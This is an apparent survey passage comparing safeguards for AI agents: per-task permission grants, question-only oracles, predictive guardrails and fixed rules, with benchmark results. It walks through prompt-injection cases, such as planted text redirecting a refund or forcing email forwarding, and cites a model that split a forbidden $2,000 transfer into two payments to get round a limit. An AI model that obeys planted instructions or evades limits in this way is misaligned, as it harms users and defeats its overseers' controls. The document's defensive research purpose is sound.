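Tiffany and colleagues designed Sapien to work without approvals during the task. As with a per-task grant, a model writes the policy at the start from the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy covers whole sequences of calls, so what the agent may do next depends on what it has already done and found. The basic notation comes from regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns in text:

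- `a . b` allows a call to `a` and then one to `b`.
- `a + b` allows one or the other.
- `a*` allows any number of calls to `a`.
- `a || b` allows both, with their steps in any order relative to each other.

A policy can also save a result under a name with the `@` sign and test later calls against it. In plain notation, the policy for "refund the person who sent me money last week" could be:

```
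list_transactions @history
. send_money(recipient = r, amount = m)

r must be someone who paid the user last week, according to history
m must be an amount the user received last week, according to history
```

The enforcer blocks any payment until the assistant has listed the transactions. It then allows one payment that passes both tests and blocks everything after that. The model that wrote the policy never sees the bank records, so text planted in a transaction cannot change the tests. The planted text can only supply values for the tests, and IntentCap would not let it supply a recipient.

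Such a policy can still have gaps because each test in Sapien's grammar checks one argument, so the two tests above do not require the recipient and the amount to come from the same payment. If a friend sent the user £40 last week and a stranger sent a penny, a hijacked assistant could pay the stranger £40. A tighter policy would have to tie the amount to the recipient. Even then, it would be unclear from the request which payer the user meant, and Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien permits every action that fits an ambiguous request.

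Tracking a sequence of calls is hard because one call can fit several parts of a policy. Suppose the assistant has to forward an invoice from Acme and reply to Bob, and both jobs begin with an inbox search. After the first search, the enforcer may not be able to determine which job the assistant has started. It tracks both possibilities, saving results separately for each, and discards one when a later call fits only the other.

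Ordinary code cannot check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. For these, the policy can call a model with a yes-or-no question and only the texts it has to compare. An attacker may be able to fool that model, but its answer can only add a restriction, so the other limits on tools, order and recipients still apply.

### Parts left open until a named source arrives

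These devices are not enough for Alice's email, because the user's request does not reveal even the kind of action she wants. Sapien handles this with `defer`, which leaves a hole in the policy until a particular source is available:

```
search_emails(sender = "alice@gmail.com",
              subject = "TODOs for the week") @todo
. defer("Do these tasks: " + todo)
```

At first, the assistant can only search for the email. Once the search returns it, the model that writes policies reads Alice's list as though the user had typed it and fills the hole with a policy for those tasks. In the Slack example, that policy could allow the assistant to look up the user's Slack name, read 20 recent emails and send one message to that name.

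The planted line in one of those 20 emails cannot affect the policy, because the user's request named only Alice's message as a source of tasks. In Progent, any result the agent reads might lead to a proposed expansion, and the approver has to catch the bad ones. In Sapien, the user's original request serves as the approval.

The drawback is that whoever writes the named source gets the user's authority for that part of the task. Tiffany and colleagues observe that someone who can edit a user's to-do list does not need prompt injection, because they could simply add a malicious task. This is fair for a list that the user keeps privately, but less reassuring for a request such as "follow the instructions in this notice" when a stranger wrote the notice.

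### Assuming that the agent obeys the attacker

A low attack success rate in an ordinary test may mean that the grant stopped the attacks, or only that the model ignored the planted instructions. Tiffany and colleagues distinguish the two with a hijacked-agent analysis. For each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, they check whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that would achieve that goal.

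They assume that the agent proposes whatever calls the attacker wants and that every yes-or-no check by a model passes. If an attacker could have influenced the text that fills a hole, they assume that the resulting policy permits every tool. They assume that the model that writes the first policy works faithfully, since it reads only trusted text. They also assume that the request comes from the user, that the tools behave as documented, and that nothing bypasses the enforcer.

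Software settles most cases. If the policy forbids a tool the attack needs, the attack fails. If the policy allows the benchmark's own example of the attack, the attack succeeds. Otherwise, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can see the policy and the goal, searches for an attack that the policy allows. The researchers decide the remaining cases by hand, because a failed search does not prove that no such attack exists.

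They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools that a model drew up for each task, in the style of an earlier system called Conseca. Besides AgentDojo, they used Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. The figures are the share of attacks that each policy ruled out:

| Model | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon sample, tool list | Toolathlon sample, Sapien |
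|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

The AgentDojo columns cover 949 attacks per model, while the Toolathlon sample has only 40. The researchers ran the full Toolathlon set of 212 attacks only with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On that set, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of attacks and the tool list ruled out 32.4%.

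The gap is wider on Toolathlon largely because of how the team chose the attacks. Toolathlon has no attacker goals, so the team wrote its own and aimed them at tools that the task requires. A tool list has to allow those tools, so it cannot stop such attacks. These attacks are realistic, but different goals would give a different gap. Sapien's model also reviewed and corrected its draft, while the tool list came from a single attempt.

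None of these figures is comparable with Progent's 1.0%. On AgentDojo, Sapien left 5–7% of the attacks possible for an agent that obeys the attacker completely. If an agent obeyed only one planted instruction in ten and the policy left 7% of the attacks possible, an ordinary test would show an attack success rate of about 0.7%, provided the agent's chance of obeying didn't depend on whether the policy allowed the attack.

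### The cost in completed tasks and time

Sapien had little effect on how many tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. On the full Toolathlon set, the completion rate with Sapien was within 4% of the rate without a policy. On a sample of 20 tasks that all four models attempted, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy.

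Failures often came from wrong guesses about data that the policy writer had not seen. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the booking system listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another case, a model's check rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the system stored the order as a single payment.

Agents completed more Toolathlon tasks with Sapien than with the tool list, although Sapien's rules are stricter. A tool list must allow or withhold each tool for the whole task, so its writer often withholds sensitive ones. One AgentDojo task was based on an emailed to-do list. The tool list excluded sending email because of the risk of a leak, so the task failed when the to-do list called for a reply. Sapien left the decision about sending email open and later allowed a reply only to the sender.

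The added time was the larger drawback. A Toolathlon task took 679 seconds on average with Sapien, 577 with the tool list and 548 with no policy. Writing the policy alone took 148 seconds. On tasks that agents completed both with and without Sapien, they needed about 20% fewer steps with it, possibly because the policy also served as an outline of the work, but this did not make up for the delay. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the average was 66–144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12–62 seconds without a policy. Filling a hole added another 74–196 seconds in tasks that had one. The checks by ordinary code took less than a millisecond per step.

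Whether agents recovered from a blocked call depended on the task. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of the blocks within one more attempt. On AgentDojo, they followed only 17 of 54 blocked calls with a call that the policy allowed. The blocked call there was usually the one that made the change the user wanted, such as updating a payment, and the agent had no other way to make that change.

### Attacks through what the agent writes

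Most of the attacks that Sapien could not rule out used permitted calls with harmful content. In one Toolathlon task, the assistant compiles interview feedback into a summary, and the attacker tries to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The assistant has to write to the summary file whether or not the attack succeeds. A policy can fix the file's name and allow only one write, but ordinary code can't check whether the summary is true. A model could compare it with the feedback, but the analysis assumes that the attacker fools every such check.

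Attacks that depend on meaning in this way made up 82.1% of those still possible on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. In some, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from a source the attacker controlled. The analysis does not count any protection from checks by models, so Sapien might stop some of these attacks in practice, but Tiffany and colleagues did not measure how many.

One AgentDojo goal, which only requires the agent to say a particular sentence in its final answer, accounted for 36% of the attacks that remained possible there. Sapien cannot prevent these attacks because, like FORGE, it does not check the final answer.

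The other gaps came from loose rules. On AgentDojo, 16.1% of the remaining attacks used permission to read, usually because the policy let the agent visit any web page, including the one the attacker chose. Limiting the pages would stop those attacks but could break tasks that require browsing. On Toolathlon, 16% succeeded because the model wrote a looser policy than the policy language required, for example by specifying the folder for a new file but not the file's name.

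The tools limit how precise a policy can be. A call to `send_money` includes the recipient and the amount, so a policy can restrict both with simple tests. A tool that runs any Python program takes the whole program as one argument, and working out what that program would do is far harder. For the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues removed such a tool from all the agents, with or without a policy, and required Sapien's policies to specify which commands the agent could run in the terminal.

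## What a broker adds over a system that only answers

A system that only answers questions needs no policy language, solver or approvals, because it holds no permissions for them to control. The argument for using a broker anyway runs as follows:

1. An oracle-only design stops the AI system from acting directly.
2. Useful answers usually lead to action by a person or a program, which uses its own permissions.
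3. The oracle does nothing to limit those permissions.
4. A broker does limit the permissions of an agent that does the work.

If all this is true, a broker limits which tools agents can use when they act, and users can delegate some work that they would have to do themselves with a system that only answers questions.

### Models are more cautious without tools

A question-answering system cannot act directly because it has no tools. Removing tools also seems to make models more careful. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight open-weight models responded to the same harmful requests in conversation and as actions to carry out with tools. All eight refused less often with tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the requests in conversation but only 10% as tool actions.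 Just showing the models the tools lowered refusals by 6 to 39 points, even when they were told to reply in words.

The models' internal activity still showed that the requests were harmful, but the models needed a stronger signal of harm to refuse to act than to refuse to talk. Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because the researchers judged conversations with a language model and judged actions by searching for particular calls. Even so, the argument for brokers leaves out this advantage of oracles. By granting a tool, a broker may also make the agent less cautious. Hiding the tools it doesn't grant might avoid some of this, but the study did not test that.

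### Permissions of the person who acts

Some answers, such as an explanation of a contract clause, need no action. For the refund, however, the user has to log in to the bank, and that login allows payments to anyone. A script that makes the payment instead typically has all the access of the person who started it. The oracle-only design does not narrow this access.

Other safeguards may still limit what people do with an oracle's answers. Banks cap transfers, companies require second signatures, and a company could put an enforcer between its staff and their tools. The broker's advantage is therefore over an oracle whose users act through ordinary accounts, which must allow everything a person's work requires. A broker also cannot control a person who reads an agent's report and acts on it independently.

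### Whether people check the answers

One objection is that a person who carries out an answer also checks it, and people know things that no grant contains, such as which friend overpaid for dinner. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that people could review and steer performed better than fully autonomous ones.

But people are much worse at checking when they already have a plausible answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions about films and could decline any of them. The researchers chose visual details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people declined 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In another, access to AI reduced correct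 answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76.

When reminded before every question that wrong answers would lose them money, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, compared with 41% for people without AI. These figures show how people treat wrong answers but don't measure how often an oracle would give one.

How software presents an answer may also matter. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. People who worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same gap. For the refund, software could have the user pick the payer from the bank statement before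 it shows the oracle's choice.

### The refund

Suppose the correct refund is £40 to Sam, and a planted email contains a stranger's account number. An oracle fooled by the email names Sam but gives the stranger's number. If the user copies that number, the money goes to the stranger, and the bank login would have allowed a much larger payment. With a broker, the enforcer would block the payment to the stranger's account, because the grant covers only last week's payers.

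The oracle may do better if the mistake is about which payer to refund. If Priya also paid the user last week, the grant allows a refund to her too. A user who had to make the payment would probably notice the wrong name. A system could both restrict payments to the list and ask the user to confirm the name.

### A 200-step office task

Suppose an assistant has to process 50 invoices in four steps each: open the invoice, find the order, update a spreadsheet and reply to the supplier. With an oracle, the user has to carry out all 200 steps, which takes 100 minutes at 30 seconds each. A busy user will probably start skimming or write a script to do the work, and the script turns the oracle into an agent with all the user's access.

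*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve every action in long chains. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible each action is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's choices and foreseeing their effects.

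A broker helps most with this kind of task. The grant could cover the invoice folder, one spreadsheet and replies to each invoice's sender, leaving only exceptions to the user. A planted line in an invoice could not make the agent write to anyone else. But the enforcer would not stop the agent from entering £1,900 as £9,100, because the grant allows it to update the spreadsheet, whereas a user who typed in each figure might notice the mistake.

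There is some evidence that guardrails need not make delegation less useful. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), an assistant called Fo completed 71% of its errands and took no unapproved action in 94% of the runs designed to tempt it into one. The underlying models alone completed 50–64% of the errands and took no unapproved action in 59–75% of those runs. Fo appears to be the researchers' own product. It also had better instructions than the models alone, so the guardrails do not explain the whole difference.

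### A dangerous technical question

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave the example of someone asking Scientist AI how to build a dangerous new weapon. The answer itself would be harmful. A question-answering system could give it, and so could an agent whose broker had granted it no tools, because an enforcer checks tool calls, not answers. A broker could withhold access to a restricted database, but that helps only if the model doesn't already know the details.

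The protection has to come from the model refusing or from a check on its answer. Rodríguez and colleagues' experiments suggest that the same model may refuse more reliably without tools. The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design could withhold the answer, but their safety argument does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor.

### Code that someone else runs

If an oracle writes a script to sort photos and the user runs it, the script can delete or upload anything the user can. The user could read it first, but people often miss problems in code that seems to work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily found defects that made the automatic checks fail, but often missed defects that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident.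 In earlier interviews, one user described not reading much of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

Those defects were ordinary bugs, whereas an attacker would presumably try to hide malicious code. A broker helps if the agent runs the script itself, in a sandbox that contains only a copy of the photo folder, but not if the agent only writes the script and the user runs it from a personal account, perhaps months later on another machine. The limit has to apply wherever the code runs.

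### Tasks that need no tools

When a system summarizes an inbox, it should not be able to send anything or pay anyone. An oracle-only design guarantees this because its developers never connected the tools for doing so. A broker has to grant the right permissions each time, and Noyan's classifier often granted ones that the task didn't need. The broker is also another piece of software that attackers can target.

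An oracle is therefore the safer choice for people who only want information. A company could send their requests to a system without tools and use a broker for tasks that require action.

### A predictor that blocks actions

An oracle can also check an agent's work. In the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, the agent proposes an action and a non-agentic predictor estimates the probability that the action would cause harm. The system blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. A broker can still decide which tools the agent has, while the guardrail checks each use of them. The guardrail might stop a refund to Priya that the grant allows, if the emails show that Sam, not Priya, overpaid.

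The guardrail also has to interpret vague rules. For "do not share private information", the predictor estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of several plausible meanings of the rule. Giving a customer's phone number to a courier might violate the rule under some meanings but not others.

Developers already use ordinary language models for similar checks. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) receives the user's instruction, the state of the screen and the proposed action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it gives a reason, and the agent can try something else. Retries let an agent correct honest mistakes, but they also give a harmful proposal more chances to get through. If a guardrail misses one harmful proposal in ten, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 41%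 (1 − 0.9⁵).

### When explanations disagree

The evidence may fit several explanations that imply very different risks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right. An average of their estimates can hide a warning from a minority. Suppose Sam's account number has changed since last month:

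| Explanation | Probability of the explanation | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Sam changed banks | 80% | 0.1% |
| Sam has two accounts and may want the other | 17% | 1% |
| An attacker planted the number | 3% | 90% |

The average risk is about 3%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the payment. A more cautious guardrail would use the highest risk under any plausible explanation, here 90%, and block the payment.

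The result then depends on which explanations count as plausible. The 2024 method ranks explanations by probability and keeps one if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that explanation and all more likely ones. The method keeps the attacker explanation when α is 0.02 but drops it when α is 0.05, in which case the highest remaining risk is 1% and the payment goes ahead.

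If α is less than δ times the probability the predictor initially assigned to the true explanation, the method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true explanation never drops out. The highest risk among the remaining explanations is then never lower than the true risk. But the predictor must have included the true explanation from the start, and nobody has an efficient way to do these calculations for realistic tasks.

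Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that chose among ten options for rewards. A reward that was too large caused an "explosion" that ended the run. The guardrail rejected almost everything when α was near zero, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward, while with α near one it rejected little and explosions were frequent.

### Rare harms and false alarms

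Most of an agent's proposed actions are harmless, so even a good guardrail can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful:

| Threshold | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 90% of harmful actions, blocks 5% of harmless ones | 9 | 1 | about 500 |
| High: catches 60% of harmful actions, blocks 0.5% of harmless ones | 6 | 4 | about 50 |

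With the low threshold, fewer than 2% of the blocked actions are harmful. It prevents three more harms than the high threshold but causes 450 more false alarms, or 150 for each extra harm prevented. If a false alarm wastes £2 of someone's time, the low threshold is worthwhile only if a harm costs more than £300 on average. The low threshold would therefore be justified for deleting a company's database but not for £40 refunds, so it makes sense to use different thresholds for different actions.

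Real guardrails have the same trade-off. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested safety models on robot instructions that only implied harm. With each threshold set to flag one or two of 71 harmless instructions, the models missed 50–90% of the harmful runs. With thresholds set to flag seven, they missed 13–62%, but also flagged up to 13 of 51 harmless control instructions.

The 2026 guardrail from Bengio and colleagues applies its threshold to the increase in the natural logarithm of the odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rise in the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 counts as 2.3, while a rise from 10% to 11% counts as 0.11. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first increase and allow the second, although the second adds about 11 times as much risk in absolute terms. This suits catastrophes with a very low initial probability better than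 it suits common, smaller harms. The guardrail also needs a safe default, because blocking an action may itself do harm, for example when the agent is paying an overdue bill.

### Small risks over a long task

A threshold for each action does not limit the risk of the whole task. In the 2024 simulation, even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%. If each of 25 actions has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

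For the 200-step office task, a 1% risk at each step would add up to an 87% chance of harm. Keeping the total at 1% would require an average risk per step of about 1 in 20,000, and testers would need far more than 20,000 actions to check the accuracy of the predictor's estimates at that level. To keep the whole deployment within its overall limit, the 2026 proposal suggests a risk budget, with each release using up part of it, but leaves changing thresholds to later work.

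### Tests of predictive guardrails

Researchers have tested guardrails that use language models to predict consequences, but not the disinterested predictor itself. *SafePred* (2026) introduces one such guardrail. With it, compliance with safety policies on a set of web tasks rose from 54.8% to 97.6%, and task success rose from 64.1% to 97.6%. On tasks with longer-term risks, SafePred and a generic defence both achieved 100% compliance, but the agent completed 35% of the tasks with SafePred and only 2.3% with the generic defence.

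Results were more mixed in a broader comparison by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They tested four models with no predictor, with a predictor the agent could consult, and with one that could block actions. These are the scores out of 100 on office-type tasks:

| Agent's model | Safety, no predictor | Safety, blocking | Completion, no predictor | Completion, blocking |
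|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking improved safety for all four models here, while optional advice lowered the safety score for two of them. On simulated household tasks, blocking raised the share of runs that were successful and confirmed safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it for the other three models. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens on office tasks and three times as many on household tasks.

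Good predictions probably did not cause all of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the feedback to Qwen with irrelevant text, its safety score rose another 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 but completion fell to 13.7. Some of the apparent safety may therefore come from stopping the agent. In separate tests, several predictors detected far fewer risks beyond the next action, which is a serious weakness for long tasks.

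A gate can also work as intended and still prevent little harm. In one test in *agent-risk* (2026), about 51% of runs led to harm without a gate. A gate that stopped the agent when a monitor raised doubts reduced this by only five percentage points.

### No direct comparison yet

No published experiment appears to have compared a system that only answers questions with a brokered agent on the same tasks. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) came closest in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two models identical requests to transfer money, with a rule against sending more than $1,000 at once or splitting a payment to avoid the limit. In some runs the models could only reply in text, and in others they had a transfer tool. The software either allowed or blocked forbidden transfers.

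When answering in text, Llama 3.1 never advised breaking the rule, and Mistral 7B did so in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. When using the tool, Llama made or attempted forbidden transfers in 12–85% of cases and Mistral in 0–76%. In one example, a model refused in text to transfer $2,000 but used the tool to send two payments of $1,000. A cap on each transfer would not stop that, but a grant that allowed only one transfer would.

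This supports the view that tools add a risk text-only tests miss. It does not show that a broker is safer than an oracle, because Yu and colleagues used a fixed limit and nobody carried out the text answers. Both models are also much older than current ones.

A fair comparison of an oracle and a broker requires two rates for each. For an oracle, these are how often it gives a harmful answer and how often someone acts on that answer. For a broker, they are how often the agent proposes a harmful action and how often the grant allows it. If 1% of an oracle's answers were harmful and people acted on 90% of those, harm would occur in 0.9% of tasks. If an agent under a broker proposed a harmful action in 10% of tasks and the grant allowed 7% of those actions, harm would occur in 0.7% of tasks. If the grant allowed 10% of them, harm would occur in 1% of tasks, and the oracle would be safer.

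The film experiments give a rough idea of how readily people accept wrong answers, and the hijacked-agent analysis of Sapien estimates how many attacks a grant allows. But these figures come from different tasks and models, so researchers cannot combine them into a comparison. A comparison would need to include the people who carry out the oracle's answers and count the tasks they never finish.

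## Fixed rules and per-task grants compared

When a task does require tools, developers can write the rules in advance or have a broker write a grant for the task. Access to GitHub shows why the choice is awkward. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that a coding assistant that connects with an older type of access token gets about 40 tools. Sixteen of them can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be safer, but the assistant could not use it if the next task were to fix a failing build.

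### An early test of Conseca

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google research prototype that writes a policy for each task. A language model reads the user's request, the tools' documentation and "trusted context", information the developers think attackers are unlikely to control. In the prototype, this included email addresses and file and folder names, but not the contents of emails. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like and the reason. Ordinary code then checks every command against the policy.

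For example, one request was to find unread work emails and reply to any urgent ones. The policy allowed the agent to send email only from the user, only to addresses at the user's company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It did not allow the agent to delete email.

Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote 20 tasks for an agent on a Linux computer with ten user accounts, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a report about it. The agent attempted each task five times under each policy:

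| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Stopped inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, permissive: anything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, restrictive: no changes at all | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The restrictive rule scored zero because every task involved changing something. Conseca and the permissive rule usually completed the same 12 tasks. Tsai and Bagdasarian report that both sometimes blocked steps a task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and that their simple agent could not find another way to do the task.

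In the forwarding test, a planted email from an employee asked for all messages about urgent security flaws. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had asked the agent to do what the emails said. A fixed rule against emailing outsiders would not have stopped the forwarding, because the employee's address was at the same company.

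This experiment from early 2025 is now mainly of historical interest. The task set was small and hand-made, the model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a single planted email is not enough to estimate an attack success rate. The fixed rules were two extremes, and a more careful developer could have written something in between, as Palumbo and colleagues later did with their provenance policy. Still, the forwarding test is a clear case where the right answer depended on the request. Tsai and Bagdasarian went on to work on Sapien, which Tiffany and colleagues tested on much larger benchmarks.

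### Six hundred office tasks

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures more directly how much access each approach leaves in place. Its data consist of 600 requests from staff in six departments of a fictional software company. The 15 permissions include running code, reading Slack messages, querying the database and emailing people outside the company. Each corresponds to a credential that a real company could issue or withhold.

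A language model wrote the requests from the company's written policy, without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it would need. Noyan independently labelled 60 of the requests and disagreed with the model on 20 of them. After reviewing the disagreements, Noyan attributed 10 to human error and eight to model error, and judged two ambiguous. Noyan was the only reviewer, so the exact split is not very reliable, but it suggests that people also find it hard to say which permissions a task needs.

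The system grants a permission only if it passes three layers:

- A role ceiling lists the most that each department's agents may ever have.
- The small classifier described earlier reads the task and predicts which permissions it needs.
- A set of prohibitions removes one permission from certain dangerous pairs.

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the requests and tested the system on the other 100. To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have 2 and three have 1, so an agent with all of them has an exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

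Suppose an engineer asks for a summary of a page in Confluence, the company's internal knowledge base. The task needs only permission to read Confluence, which Noyan treats as low-risk, so its weight is 1. Reading the database has a weight of 3. The possible grants score as follows:

| Grant | Exposure left | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | 0% |
| Everything in the engineering ceiling | 26 | 5/31, or 16% |
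| Confluence and the database | 4 | 27/31, or 87% |
| Confluence only | 1 | 30/31, or 97% |
| Nothing | 0 | 100% |

The last row shows that a grant can get the best score on this measure while making the task impossible, so the measure means little without the share of tasks that lack a permission they need.

Across the 100 test tasks, the averages were:

| Layers in use | Exposure removed |
|---|---|
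| Role ceiling | 27.9% |
| Classifier | 84.2% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% |
| Role ceiling, classifier and prohibitions | 84.4% |

The classifier accounted for nearly all of the effect. The ceiling's extra 0.2 points came from two tasks in which it removed a permission the classifier had correctly granted, so it was slightly harmful in normal operation.

Little of the remaining exposure was avoidable. The average grant from the ceiling and classifier together had a weight of 4.85, of which only 0.53 was for permissions the task did not need. The headline figure looks better because it is measured against an agent with every permission, which few companies would allow. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that the role ceiling left.

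These percentages measure access rather than attacks, since Noyan ran no agents and included no malicious requests. An attacker may need only one of the remaining permissions.

### Missing permissions

The classifier granted too little access on 21% of tasks, so about one task in five at a real company would fail or wait for someone to approve more access.

The classifier gives a confidence score for each permission, and the system grants those above a threshold. Raising the threshold prevents over-grants but causes more under-grants. Noyan tried six settings with the small classifier and with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5:

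| Model and setting | Average precision | Tasks missing a permission |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, most permissive | 0.832 | 16% |
| Small classifier, recommended | 0.915 | 21% |
| Small classifier, strictest | 0.941 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, most permissive | 0.697 | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.895 | 22% |

Noyan required a precision of 0.90 and allowed at most 10% of tasks to be left without a permission they needed. The two settings that reached that precision left 21% and 27% of tasks without one.

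A fixed rule helped more than any change of threshold. When Noyan modelled the decision about external email as a fixed allowlist instead of using the classifier, precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940 and the share of tasks missing a permission fell from 21% to 18%.

Noyan attributes the remaining errors to permissions that are too coarse. That fits the over-grants, 58% of which involved just three permissions, but is less convincing for the under-grants, which were spread fairly evenly over twelve. The training set had only 500 examples, so more data might well reduce the under-grants.

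A company could also start in what Noyan calls observe-only mode. The agent keeps every tool within its role ceiling, and the system records each call that the narrower grant would have blocked. This protects against nothing at first, but the company can see how often the grants would have interrupted legitimate work.

### Prohibitions that never applied

The prohibitions cover three pairs of permissions:

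- If an agent can read the database and access the internet, it loses internet access.
- If it can read the database and email outsiders, it loses external email.
- If it can read uploaded files and access the internet, it loses internet access.

Some departments are exempt from the database rules because their normal work needs both permissions. Finance, for example, reads the database and writes to outside auditors. Without the exemptions, the rules applied to seven of the 100 test tasks and removed a needed permission from six of them.

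With the exemptions, the rules never applied at any of the small classifier's six settings, because the classifier never granted a non-exempt department both permissions in a prohibited pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less precise. At its most permissive setting, the rules applied in four tasks and removed a needed permission in three of them.

The prohibitions matter if an attacker gets past the classifier. The agent then has everything in its role ceiling, and the ceilings of three departments do contain prohibited pairs:

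| Department | Exposure before and after prohibitions | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 26 → 23 | 9 of 150 |
| Data and Analytics | 22 → 19 | 28 of 90 |
| Security | 26 → 23 | 20 of 90 |

In each case the agents lost internet access, which has a weight of 3. Removing it was a modest gain considering how many tasks that blocked.

The rules blocked mostly harmless tasks because they applied to the permissions an agent held, not the ones it used. Every department's ceiling allows agents to read uploaded files, so the rule against combining that permission with internet access blocked analysts who wanted live data from the web. None of the 28 tasks it blocked needed an uploaded file. Across all the rules, only one of the 57 blocked tasks needed both permissions in the forbidden pair.

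Noyan proposes checking the prohibitions at run time. An agent could hold both permissions, and the enforcer would block the second only after the agent had used the first. This should let almost all of those tasks go ahead, but Noyan has not tested it.

### Tasks nobody foresaw

Noyan's role ceilings also show how easily people leave things out of fixed rules. The first version, based on the company's written policy, conflicted with the generated requests in 46 places. Engineers, for instance, had no permission to read email, although the requests were written as if engineers received it. After Noyan expanded some ceilings, clarified the policy and generated the requests again, three conflicts remained. A real company would discover such gaps when its agents stopped working.

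Rules that suit one set of tasks can fail badly on another. *ActGov* (2026) has a model write fixed rules from sample tasks and attacks. An agent completed 76.7% of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks with no rules, 60.0% with rules developed for AgentDyn, and 10.0% with rules developed for AgentDojo.

Joos and Pradel found a similar problem with programming agents. Their system, AgentBouncer, checks system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A fixed profile of 60 rules allows routine operations. For anything else, a language model assesses whether the operation is safe and whether the task needs it. Like a per-task grant, this check takes the user's request into account, but the model makes the decision during the task.

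They paired 85 malicious goals with real programming tasks and tried each in four ways, which made 340 attacks:

| Limit on the agent | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec's handwritten rules | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| AgentBouncer's profile alone | 0% | 8.2% |
| AgentBouncer's profile and model | 10.6% | 72.9% |

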